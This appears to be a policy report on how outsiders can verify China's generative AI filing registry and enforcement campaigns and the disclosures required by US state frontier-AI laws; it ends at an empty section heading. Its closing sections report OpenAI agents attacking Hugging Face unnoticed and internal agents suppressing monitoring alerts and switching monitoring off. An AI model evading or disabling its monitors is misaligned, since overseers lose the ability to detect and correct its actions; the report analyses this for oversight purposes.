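Before the first list, outsiders depended on journalists. In late January 2024, *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (林, 2024), a report for the technology site TMTPost, put the number of approved models at just over 40. The CAC later reported 64 as of the end of December 2023, so the press had missed roughly a third of them.

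The table gives the CAC's running totals. The latest row comes from the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026). The other rows come from reports of earlier CAC statements. Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) took the first two filing totals from a CAC report, and CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) gives the third. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the end-of-2025 totals and that year's additions. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (第一财经, 2026), from the business news outlet Yicai, cover two of the later notices.

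| End of | Filed services | Registered applications | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – | Cui |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 | Cui; MLex |
| March 2025 | 346 | – | CGTN |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 | Mondaq |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Sabio |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 第一财经 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 国家网信办 |

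These totals do not measure how many models or companies China has, because companies often file several services, sometimes through subsidiaries, and a registered application runs on a model that someone else has filed. Trivium found 66 records connected to Alibaba and its affiliates, 37 to the games and internet company NetEase, and three to DeepSeek, whose model drew worldwide attention in early 2025. Across all its records, 971 had "large model" in their names, but Trivium suspected that most of these were lightly adjusted copies of a few well-known models.

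Outsiders can also misread the totals by mixing the lists. Trivium counted 505 generative AI records in April 2025, while the CAC's total for filings was 346 at the end of March. The gap of 159 is about the size one would expect if Trivium had included registered applications, which grew from 105 to 435 during 2025. Trivium then added 3,234 older algorithm records and described the sum, 3,739, as the number of generative AI tools operating in China, although it warned that some were probably duplicates.

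### What the lists leave out

The CAC lists the services that pass, but not the ones that fail or what was wrong with them. A foreign reader who sees that 133 services completed filing in September and October 2026 cannot tell whether 140 applied or 500 did. Even Chinese officials might find refusals hard to count, because a company that fails at the provincial level can fix the problem and resubmit. Beijing's internet office also guides applicants one by one, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a report of a city press conference. A regulator that works this way could be strict and still refuse very few services outright.

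The CAC does not seem to remove services from its totals. It describes them as cumulative, and the published figures fit that description. The 446 filings that MLex reports for 2025 bring the total from 302 at the end of 2024 to exactly 748, and another 48 by the end of February make 796. Later notices also add up wherever the number of new entries is available. Some of the chatbots filed in 2023 have surely closed since, so the total is probably higher than the number of services still running. If the CAC cancelled a filing because a service had become dangerous, the total would not show it.

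The list also doesn't show when a company applied, so readers cannot check Beijing's claim that it has cut the average filing time to two months. Apple's filing number is Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057, according to *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家, and the CAC recorded the filing as complete on 8 July 2026. If the first eight digits are the date the application entered the system, Apple waited almost 13 months. But IT之家 does not explain what the digits mean, so this reading is a guess and a poor basis for estimating the regulator's speed.

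The list also omits test results, so a service that barely passed looks the same as one that did extremely well. It does not identify which version of the model officials tested, either. When Apple updated the Chinese certification records for its recent iPhones in September 2026, it added the filing numbers of two Alibaba models along with its own. The number for Qwen was ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901, which Alibaba was still using after releasing several generations of Qwen since 2023.

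The CAC records some changes to filings. Its November notice includes one service whose filing details changed in September and October. Apple's entry expanded the same month to cover tablets and laptops, according to a headline that accompanied 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). But more than 1,100 services were already on file at the end of August, and companies must have updated far more than one of them over the next two months. Either most updates don't count as changes to a filing, or companies don't report them. In both cases, a foreign reader can't tell whether the CAC has looked at the model people are using today.

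### What an entry is worth

Despite its gaps, the list shows much about who has filed. Trivium argues that no comparable record exists of every generative algorithm available to the American public, and that China's records reveal companies foreigners would otherwise have missed. Trivium calculated from its spreadsheet that about 22% of the tools belonged to organisations with ties to the state, that five places, led by Beijing, accounted for almost 80%, and that foreign companies had filed 0.5%. These figures would be hard for anyone in Washington to assemble from company websites.

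An entry is therefore good evidence that a particular company dealt with the authorities and that they let the service go ahead. Faking entries on a large scale would be quite difficult, because the companies are real, their products must show the numbers, and provincial offices publish their own batches. In November 2026, Beijing announced 106 newly registered services and Guangdong announced three filed ones. A reader could compare the sum of the provincial batches with the national total. A match would show that officials kept consistent records, but not that they tested anything, since the provincial offices and the CAC belong to the same system.

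Official counts may disagree even when they are honest. In January 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) put the city's filed models at more than 200, or 30% of the national total. The CAC's national total had reached 748 by then, and Beijing still had only 216 filed models at the end of February, so its true share in January was at most 29%. The city probably divided by an older national total. An analyst who treated every such mismatch as evidence of deception would raise many false alarms.

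An entry is much weaker evidence of how strict the review was, and it is little evidence at all if a lax office would have approved the same service. The two most informative facts about the review, the unfiltered test accounts and the provincial office's own tests, come from instructions to applicants rather than from the list. Washington would have to trust that officials follow those instructions carefully.

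Foreign readers also depend on news reports that often get the details wrong. When the CAC announced Apple's filing in July 2026, *蘋果AI進入大陸有譜？*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, attributed the notice to China's industry ministry. It also reported that a safety assessment would follow the filing, though the Guangzhou guide puts the assessment first. *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, named the right regulator but wrongly reported that the 2023 measures had taken effect that same day. Officials relying on either story could misunderstand what Apple had passed.

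### What an absence is worth

A service may be missing from the list of filed services for innocent reasons. It may serve only a company's own staff or customers abroad. It may be an application that uses somebody else's filed model, in which case it belongs on the registration list. The owner may have filed it under a subsidiary's name, or officials may still be reviewing it. But it may also have failed the review, or the company may never have applied. The CAC evidently believes that some companies never applied, since it made unfiled services a target of a national campaign in 2026.

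A company's absence from the lists is more informative when it has said publicly that it wants to launch. Apple announced its AI features in 2024 but did not offer them in mainland China, saying that the date depended on regulators. It appeared on a CAC list in July 2026, along with six other on-device services, including those of Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung. An analyst in Washington could reasonably conclude that the approval requirement is enforced, since it can keep one of the world's richest companies from offering AI features in China for about two years. The delay might have had little to do with safety testing, though, because Apple also needed a Chinese partner for some features and relations between the two countries were poor.

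A foreign government could learn more by drawing its own sample of services and looking them up. The sample would have to come from products that Chinese people use, because services taken from the lists would always match. If a researcher chose 100 public chatbots at random and found all of them on one of the lists, she could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of such chatbots were operating without approval. A sample from Chinese app stores would probably understate that share because, as Yin and colleagues note, the stores must check some AI services before offering them. Websites and small programs inside other apps would provide a stricter test.

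A study like this would measure compliance with the duty to file, and it is one of the few checks on the system that a distrustful rival could carry out without the Chinese government's help. The researcher would still have to decide whether each missing service needed to file, and some of those decisions would be open to dispute because the public-opinion test is vague.

### What the rate of growth is worth

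New filings increased during 2026. The CAC recorded 48 in January and February, 72 in March and April, 120 in May and June, 124 in July and August, and 133 in September and October. New registrations per two-month period rose from 46 to 224 over the same months. These increases may not mean that China is applying its rules more seriously.

The campaign against unfiled services may have caused the rise in filings. It began in April, shortly before the largest jump, and a company that feared punishment would have had good reason to apply. But filings would also rise if officials made the review easier or if more companies launched AI products. Beijing's effort to shorten the process could have raised the numbers without any change in standards. January and February are also a poor baseline, because China's longest holiday falls in that period.

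Growth in the lists can support opposite conclusions. One American reader could say that 133 approvals in two months, roughly three per working day, are too many for serious review, while another could say they prove how many companies the regulator has brought under control. Both would need to know how many officials review the applications and how many applications they reject. If the CAC published the number of applications alongside the number of approvals, without naming any companies, foreign readers could at least tell whether approvals rose because there were more applications or because a larger share passed. They would still not know whether a higher pass rate meant that the companies had improved or that the examiners had become more lenient.

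## China's penalties, campaigns and private instructions

The CAC's lists show which services completed filing, but not what happened to companies that skipped filing or broke the rules after filing. Foreign governments can learn some of this from the totals the CAC publishes during its national campaigns and the few individual cases it describes. Much other enforcement happens in meetings and messages between officials and companies, and foreigners learn of it only if somebody mentions it in public.

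### The 2026 campaign

On 30 April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. According to the state news agency Xinhua (*China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*, 2026), the campaign would mainly target harmful content, but officials would also check whether companies had registered their large models, how they reviewed the models for safety and how secure their training data was.

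*網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, lists seven targets for each of the two phases of the CAC's four-month AI campaign. The first dealt mostly with products and the companies behind them. Its targets included unfiled models, weak filters, unsafe or deliberately poisoned training data, missing labels and poor safety management of open-source models. The second dealt mostly with content, such as fake news, impersonation, violent or vulgar material, and "digital swill", the CAC's term for mass-produced nonsense.

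The table compares the two phases with the first phase of a similar campaign in 2025. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

| Campaign phase | Items of content removed | Accounts acted against | Websites, apps and other AI products acted against |
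|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | 960,000 | 3,700 | 3,500 |
| 2026, first phase | 6 million | 26,000 | 14,000 |
| 2026, second phase | 5.61 million | 49,000 | 2,400 |

The last row is not the total for the whole 2026 campaign, because the CAC had already reported more than 6 million removals in July. The CAC's notice of 2 September describes the figures as cumulative but gives no starting date, and 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), from a Guangzhou newspaper group, reports them as totals since the campaign began. If the two phases do not overlap, the campaign removed about 11.6 million items and acted against 75,000 accounts and 16,400 products.

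### What a total can prove

The 2026 totals are far larger than the 2025 totals, but they do not show that enforcement became stricter. In the first phase, the CAC reported about six times as many removals as a year earlier. According to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), people in China made more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. If unlawful material grew anything like that fast, the authorities removed a smaller share of it in 2026. The CAC does not estimate how much unlawful material there is, so outsiders cannot calculate the share.

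The totals also depend on who is counting. In June 2025, TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported that Shanghai alone had removed more than 820,000 posts and taken down about 2,700 AI agents. Shanghai's figures equalled about 85% of the removals and 77% of the products in the national totals that MLex summarised eleven days later, but only 38% of the accounts. Shanghai is home to some large platforms, but Weibo, Baidu and Kuaishou are based in Beijing, so either other provinces did very little or local offices count different things. The second explanation is more likely because Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of the year, shows that Shanghai's count included material that platforms had blocked as well as deleted.

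It is also unclear how much of this is enforcement by the state. Under the labelling measures of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), users must declare AI-generated content, and platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and mark content they suspect is AI-generated. Platforms therefore do much of the policing. In the September notice, the CAC wrote that the accounts in its examples had been dealt with "according to law and agreement", presumably meaning the contract between a platform and its user. A platform that closes an account for breaking its terms may be acting on an official order, or it may be acting on its own, as an American platform would.

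The examples in the notice would be hard to check. The CAC gave no dates or links and replaced part of each account's name with asterisks, so one Weibo account appears as "天**小". A patient reader of Chinese might identify a few of the accounts from old posts, but would have no way to check the other 49,000.

These figures are good evidence that the CAC can get every large Chinese platform to search for the same kinds of content at the same time. But Washington would most like to know how strictly the CAC treats AI developers, and the figures are poor evidence of that, because a regulator that policed only vulgar videos and never examined an AI model could publish the same totals.

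Adding up penalties from different campaigns can also overstate AI enforcement, because some campaigns have little to do with each other. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reported penalties against 13,421 accounts in February. In May, MLex (2026) summarised a statement about more than 98,000 accounts, a larger number than both phases of the AI campaign combined. But that crackdown targeted independent online publishers, some of whom had only failed to cite their sources.

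### ByteDance's three apps

The CAC took its clearest public action against a major AI company two days before it announced the campaign. On 28 April 2026 it accused three ByteDance products of failing to label AI-generated content properly: the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang, and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 generative AI measures and the labelling rules. Local officials summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problem, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible.

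Chen and Cash reported for Reuters that the CAC gave no details of these measures, so the public does not know which staff were penalised or how. It is also unclear from the news reports whether the visible labels, the hidden ones, or both were missing.

Even so, this announcement is much more useful to a foreign government than a campaign total. ByteDance's staff, business partners and competitors would probably notice if the CAC had invented the case. An outsider could also have checked part of it by saving images from Jimeng AI in March, making new ones in May, and comparing the labels and metadata. If the labels improved right after 28 April, the most likely explanation would be that the CAC had forced the change. A foreign institute could save a few hundred files from the main Chinese services every month at very little cost, and would then have a baseline whenever the CAC announced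 a similar action.

### The September cases

On 15 September the CAC published ten cases as examples of its recent work. Eight were about hacked websites, leaked data or the misuse of personal information, and two were about AI. The CAC identified each offender only by its province or city and line of business, as in "a certain technology company in Sichuan".

The Sichuan company offered AI chat and image generation through a mini-program, a small application inside the messaging app WeChat. The output had no visible labels, even when users exported it, and the files had no hidden labels in their metadata. The company had also failed to carry out a required security assessment. Officials ordered it to take the mini-program offline.

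The other case involved a company in Jiangsu whose two websites worked as an "API relay", passing users' questions to other companies' models and returning the answers. The company had not carried out the security assessment that the CAC requires of such services. Local officials told it to correct this, issued a warning and ordered strict treatment of those responsible.

| Offender | Breach | Sanction | Withheld or unclear |
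|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI | Inadequate labelling | Summons, order to correct, warning, penalties for staff | Details of the labelling failure, staff names and penalties |
| Sichuan company | No visible or hidden labels, no security assessment | Mini-program taken offline | Company and app names, number of users |
| Jiangsu company | No security assessment for two relay websites | Order to correct, warning, strict treatment of those responsible | Company and website names, models involved, what happened to staff |

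Officials fined neither AI company, although they fined offenders in six of the other eight cases. The CAC did not give the size of any fine. It did publish other details, such as the 5,000 face records that a property company in Chongqing had collected and the 73 serious, exploitable flaws that remained in a hospital's network after officials had ordered repairs. It could presumably have described the AI cases just as precisely without naming anyone.

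The meaning of the Jiangsu case depends on which models the websites relayed. 田畅's *清查AI中转站*, a commentary in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报, describes a wider check on relays that give people in China access to foreign models such as GPT and Claude. If the Jiangsu websites were among these relays, the CAC may have been closing a route around its approval system for foreign AI. If they used Chinese models that had already completed filing, it was making a reseller responsible for its own service. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026), a newsletter on Chinese data rules, stresses the reseller's responsibility. It warns companies not to assume that the model's developer carries all the legal duties, but adds that not every product built on another company's model necessarily needs an assessment.

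A distrustful official in Washington could not confirm either case, because the mini-program is gone and "a certain technology company in Jiangsu" could be any of thousands. The CAC could easily have invented both cases, but it would have had little reason to, since the notice was in Chinese and mainly warned Chinese companies about what they could be punished for.

Counting only the CAC's cases would also miss penalties from other authorities. National Law Review's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026) describes a February notice from the market regulator, which also handles some intellectual property disputes, on unfair competition involving AI.

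### Instructions that officials do not publish

Chinese regulators often begin with a summons (约谈), a meeting at which officials tell a company's managers what is wrong and what they should do about it. The meeting does not have to lead to a fine or a written penalty. Officials sometimes announce these meetings as a warning to others. According to Mondaq's review, Shanghai's internet office summoned the operator of the companion app 筑梦岛 in June 2025 because the app's virtual characters had produced vulgar content. The number of unannounced summonses is unknown.

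The CAC's September notice briefly describes some of this work. Zhejiang's officials held separate compliance consultations with the province's main platforms and urged them to improve their internal controls. Guangdong's officials told the operators of several apps, one by one, to correct violations. The notice doesn't name the companies or describe the corrections.

Private instructions can be quicker than a formal penalty, spare the company embarrassment, and keep a weakness secret until it is fixed. If an official finds that a chatbot will explain how to attack a power station, publishing the finding before the repair would be reckless. But an observer in Washington can't distinguish a regulator that privately corrects many such faults from one that never looks for them.

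Later reports can also change the account of what happened. The CAC's notice described Guangdong's meeting with the main platforms as a regular working meeting, but 羊城派 reported it as a collective summons. According to the article, the regulator had also pressed the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot to inspect themselves, while the notice lists them only as examples of services that had tightened their controls. The reporter may have known more than the CAC published, or may have made a routine notice sound tougher. An analyst who relied on the article alone would count several enforcement actions that are not in the notice.

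### Officials in the laboratories

The private contacts that would matter most to a foreign government are those about the most capable models. Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, describe such contacts in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an opinion article published in a Mexican newspaper the month after the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. They write that the Chinese government has sent officials from the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, to the country's AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

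They mention the visits in one sentence, without a source, a date, the names of the laboratories or the result. Both follow the subject professionally, so the claim deserves attention, but it is much weaker evidence than the ByteDance announcement. It also describes a discussion, and the officials may not have asked for anything.

If the visits took place, their purpose is still unclear. Officials might worry that criminals would use a powerful model for cyberattacks. They might also want to stop American companies from downloading and studying the best Chinese open-weight models, or to keep a commercial advantage at home. The planning commission's presence would fit any of these motives. Lee and Hedlin suggest dividing AI safety work among Chinese agencies, with the CAC setting safety expectations and the commission weighing the effects on investment and on how widely companies use AI. They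 also point out that some Chinese agencies lack technical expertise, and that many experts work at private institutes with no power to demand access to a company's models.

If the officials got their way, outsiders might notice that a Chinese laboratory that usually publishes its models' parameters had kept its next model to itself, or offered it only as an online service. But a laboratory may hold back a model for its own reasons. Lee and Hedlin describe a framework from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the organisation Concordia that sorts models into green, yellow and red. Developers can publish green models in full, release yellow ones in stages or through controlled access, and suspend red ones pending review. A laboratory that followed this framework, or one that wanted to charge for its best model, would behave much like one that had received a private order.

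### Is enforcement selective?

The public record gives several reasons to be sceptical of China's enforcement. Campaigns targeted unfiled services in both 2025 and 2026, so the first evidently did not eliminate them. 田畅 writes that small developers, businesses and researchers had long depended on relays to reach foreign models, which suggests that the authorities tolerated many relays until they decided to act. Penalties also differed, with ByteDance receiving warnings for poor labelling and the Sichuan company having to take its mini-program offline.

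That last comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the Sichuan company had also skipped its security assessment and, as far as the reports show, ByteDance had not. More broadly, the sceptic argues that the state has good reason to go easy on its strongest AI companies, because it wants them to compete with American ones. CSET's translators had a similar doubt about the national standard.

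The rival explanation is that large companies receive fewer formal penalties because private pressure works better on them. A company that launches new services every few months needs the regulator's cooperation each time, so a company like ByteDance may take a warning from the CAC more seriously than a fine it could easily pay. Large companies have also usually gone through filing, while the operator of an obscure mini-program may never have spoken to an official. If this explanation is right, most public penalties would probably fall on small companies even if the regulator treated all companies equally.

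The CAC's description of its methods supports this reading to some extent. In the September notice, it said it would punish operators of apps and websites who refused to correct violations, with measures ranging from warnings and fines to removal or closure. On this account, a formal penalty often means persuasion has failed. The ByteDance case also shows that the CAC is willing to publicly embarrass one of China's largest technology companies.

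A researcher could settle part of the argument by collecting images from twenty large services and twenty small ones and comparing how often they carry hidden labels. Equal rates would suggest that leniency towards large companies has not weakened their compliance. If the large services did worse, the sceptic would have a strong case, at least on labelling.

It would be risky to assume that a regulator who enforces labelling rules well would do the same for rules on the most advanced models. Labelling is a small burden for ByteDance and none for the state, so a regulator could enforce it honestly and consistently but fail to enforce a restriction that would slow a leading laboratory. Weak enforcement against vulgar videos also would not prove that officials would ignore a model that could cripple the country's banks.

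### Penalties for catastrophic risk

None of the published penalties described here was for catastrophic risk. ByteDance's penalty concerned labels, the Sichuan company's concerned labels and a missing assessment, and the Jiangsu company's concerned a missing assessment, which the CAC connected to "content security risks". Mondaq's broader review of Chinese enforcement likewise found that penalties in 2025 were mainly about content and filing. *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection* (Luo, 2026) identifies three priorities for enforcing data law in 2026: transfers of personal information abroad, data collection by apps, and data security incidents.

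The nearest example in the CAC's campaign reports is about a company's own safeguards. *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*, from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, lists the developer MiniMax among the companies the CAC held up as good examples after the first phase. MiniMax had been identifying and blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. This suggests the regulator approves of safeguards against cybercrime, but not that it would punish a company without them.

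The campaign's first phase covered the safety of open-source models, and the authorities removed nine open-source datasets. The reports do not describe the contents of these datasets, which could have included material for training a dangerous model but could just as easily have been pornography, stolen personal data or politically banned text.

The lack of such penalties is weak evidence that China ignores these dangers, because its binding rules give officials few clear duties to enforce. According to Mondaq's review, an October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that mentions monitoring and assessing risks, which might one day support such a penalty. For now, a Chinese official who found a dangerous ability in a model would probably deal with it through a private instruction that foreigners would not hear about.

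Washington would learn more from even one announcement that the CAC had delayed an unnamed model over cyberattacks than from another million deleted posts. It could not check the claim, but it could ask about it.

### Reaching the record from abroad

Foreigners can read much of what the CAC chooses to announce. Xinhua's website carries the full Chinese text of both September notices. Records beyond these announcements are harder to reach. Some Chinese government websites do not load for visitors abroad, and it is often difficult to tell a deliberate block from a badly run server. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut many foreign institutions off from dissertations and statistical yearbooks, and commercial databases of Chinese company records have also restricted foreign users. An analyst in Washington may be unable to look up a Jiangsu company that received a warning in 2026,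 even in records that someone inside China might be able to search.

Court judgments could provide a partly independent check on penalties, since a company challenging one would have to dispute the regulator's account before a judge. But Chinese courts now publish far fewer judgments online than they did at the start of the decade. If a foreign researcher finds no case about an AI penalty, it may be because no company sued or the court did not publish the judgment.

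Most foreign readers therefore depend on people who summarise and translate the notices, some of whom charge. Trivium China's *CAC names and shames ByteDance over AI labeling* (2026) gives non-subscribers only the opening lines. Free reports can mislead in small ways. Chen and Cash used the Chinese names of ByteDance's products, while TechNode and China Daily called the video editor CapCut, the name ByteDance uses abroad, so an American could conclude that the CAC had found fault with the app on her own phone. Trivium called the companion app Cici, while TechNode and China Daily called it Cat Box.

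Larger mistakes can reverse a company's record. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application*, an entry in an international database of regulation, describes the July results as coming from an investigation "involving Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu, and DeepSeek" and gives its status as "under investigation". Xiyu is MiniMax's Chinese name, which few foreigners would recognise. The entry makes the five companies look like suspects, but Global Times and etnet reported that the CAC had praised them for improving their controls. An analyst using this database to count investigations of leading Chinese laboratories would include five that the CAC never announced.

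The English translation of a single verb can mislead a foreign government. Global Times reported that authorities had removed more than 14,000 AI products during the first phase. The Chinese word in etnet's account, 處置, means only that they dealt with the products, which could include issuing a warning or ordering changes. A government that counted all 14,000 as shutdowns would overestimate how harsh the campaign was. If it later found many of the products still running, it might wrongly accuse Beijing of inventing the figure.

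## What US state laws make AI companies publish

Most of the public evidence about California's enforcement comes from the companies, whereas in China it comes mostly from the regulator. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish documents about their safety work on their websites, where Chinese officials can read them as soon as Californian officials can. These documents show what companies say they do. To learn whether California enforces these commitments, a foreign reader has to look at what happens when someone accuses a company of breaking them.

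### Which companies have to publish

The text that AGORA reproduces defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take about 116 days to perform that many. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

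The revenue threshold exempts small companies, but it also exempts rich ones that have not yet started selling anything. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no customers could train a model as capable as any of OpenAI's, and it would have to publish only a short factual report when it released the model. It would not risk a fine under SB 53 for skipping that report, because the law's penalties apply only to large developers.

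The definitions don't mention where a company is headquartered. A Chinese developer that passed both thresholds and offered its model in California might therefore have to publish the same documents as OpenAI, though California would probably struggle to collect a penalty from it. If the Attorney General's office questioned such a company, Beijing could learn more about California's methods from the company than from anything published online.

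### The framework and the transparency report

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects listed in the law. The most important are the thresholds at which the company would treat a model's abilities as potentially catastrophic, the steps it would take once a model reached one, and its review before releasing a model or using it extensively itself. The company must also explain how it uses outside evaluators, protects its models' parameters from theft, responds to serious incidents, and manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the people overseeing it.

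A company has to describe its approach to each subject, but the law sets no minimum standard. A company that plans to use outside evaluators only when it finds them helpful could probably comply by saying so. Companies also choose their own thresholds. But a large developer can face a penalty if it breaks the framework it published. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a prosecutor can more easily prove that a company broke a specific commitment. A reader in Beijing could start comparing American companies by counting how many commitments this specific each framework contains.

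The transparency report is due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and whatever else they did to follow the framework. Developers may put all this in a system card, the longer technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

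| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year | Anyone |
| Changed framework, with reasons | Large developers | Within 30 days of a material change | Anyone |
| Transparency report, basic facts | All frontier developers | By the model's release | Anyone |
| Transparency report, risk summaries | Large developers | By the model's release | Anyone |
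| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Cal OES |

Read literally, the 30-day rule lets a company loosen a commitment, release a model the next day and publish the new wording weeks later. Outsiders could catch this by saving a copy of every framework each week and comparing the dates of changes with those of new releases. The company would also have to publish its reasons for the change, and readers could judge whether they were convincing.

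The last row of the table matters most to a rival. The law treats a model as released when the company makes it available to others, unless the company lends it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers therefore publishes no transparency report on it. The company promises in its public framework how it will manage such models, but it sends a summary of the risks it found only to Cal OES, the state's emergency office, which must keep the summary confidential.

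### What companies may black out

A company may redact its published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 does not require companies to send the state the unredacted text. California's officials may therefore know no more about a blacked-out passage than an official in Beijing does, unless they demand the original. The five-year retention rule preserves the original as evidence for a lawsuit, but a prosecutor still has to obtain it.

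National-security redactions are also meant to keep information from Beijing, among others, so the test results that would reassure it most are among those a company has the best reason to remove. A redaction notice is still somewhat useful, because a company that says it removed two pages of results on biological weapons to protect public safety has publicly claimed that it ran the tests, and it risks a penalty if that claim is materially false. The number of redactions is much less useful, because careful and evasive companies would both make many. A company can also avoid redacting, because it has to publish only summaries of its assessments. It can leave an awkward detail out of the summary, apparently without having to explain the omission. The ban on misleading statements limits this, but proving that a summary is misleading requires knowing what the full assessment contains.

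### What New York and Illinois add

The laws in New York and Illinois copy most of this. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. It also reports that OpenAI has endorsed the common model as the basis of a national standard that OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

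New York's RAISE Act adds an office to oversee developers, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). If the office reported how many companies it had questioned and how often it had asked for changes, it could give Beijing information that California does not.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the only one of the three state laws to require outside audits, which will be annual from 2028. It closely follows the other two in every other respect that matters to a foreign reader, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits would give Beijing a second source on each company, but only if enough of the auditors' findings are public.

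### Reading a report from Beijing

A Chinese ministry official reading the transparency report for a new American model may want to know how much of it to believe. The table lists what SB 53 requires a large developer to include.

| Content of the report | What he could do from abroad | What he would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, types of output | Use the model | Almost nothing |
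| Intended uses and restrictions | Read the terms of use and try a forbidden request | How often the company acts against users who break the terms |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Compare it with the assessments the framework promises | Whether the company ran them as described |
| Results of the assessments | Run similar tests on the public version | How the model behaved without its safeguards |
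| Role of outside evaluators | Read what the evaluators publish, or ask them | How much access they had, if they do not say |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Compare them with the framework | Nearly everything |

The least important facts are the easiest to check. For the rest, the official's best tool is the framework, because he can compare it with another public document without access to the model. An American watchdog group made this kind of comparison in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software.

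OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. Its framework called for special safeguards on such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before the release, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the safety report released with the model had explained that the extra safeguards were intended only for models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently over long periods.

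The Chinese official could check some of OpenAI's statements more easily than others. The high-risk classification is believable, because a company has little reason to exaggerate how dangerous its product is, unless it wants to advertise the product's power. He could check the dispute over wording himself by comparing the two documents. But OpenAI's defence works only if GPT-5.3-Codex could not work independently for long periods, and on that point he would be relying mainly on OpenAI's tests and its view of what counts as long. Someone with access to the model could test it on long tasks, but might disagree with OpenAI about what counts as long.

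He would have found another kind of statement much harder to check. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. Nobody outside the company could have tested that claim by using a released model, because it concerned experimental ones. By its own account, OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. An employee who wrote a reassuring statement about monitoring that week could therefore have been honest but wrong, so even readers who were sure of the company's good faith should not have relied on it.

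Bad news that a company publishes about itself is better evidence. The Associated Press reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Legal pressure may have prompted the disclosure, which came only days after California served its subpoena, but OpenAI had also been publishing findings about the July attack since August. A Chinese analyst could not tell whether the subpoena was the cause, but could be fairly confident that the fault was real, since OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain by inventing it.

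### What happened to the Codex complaint

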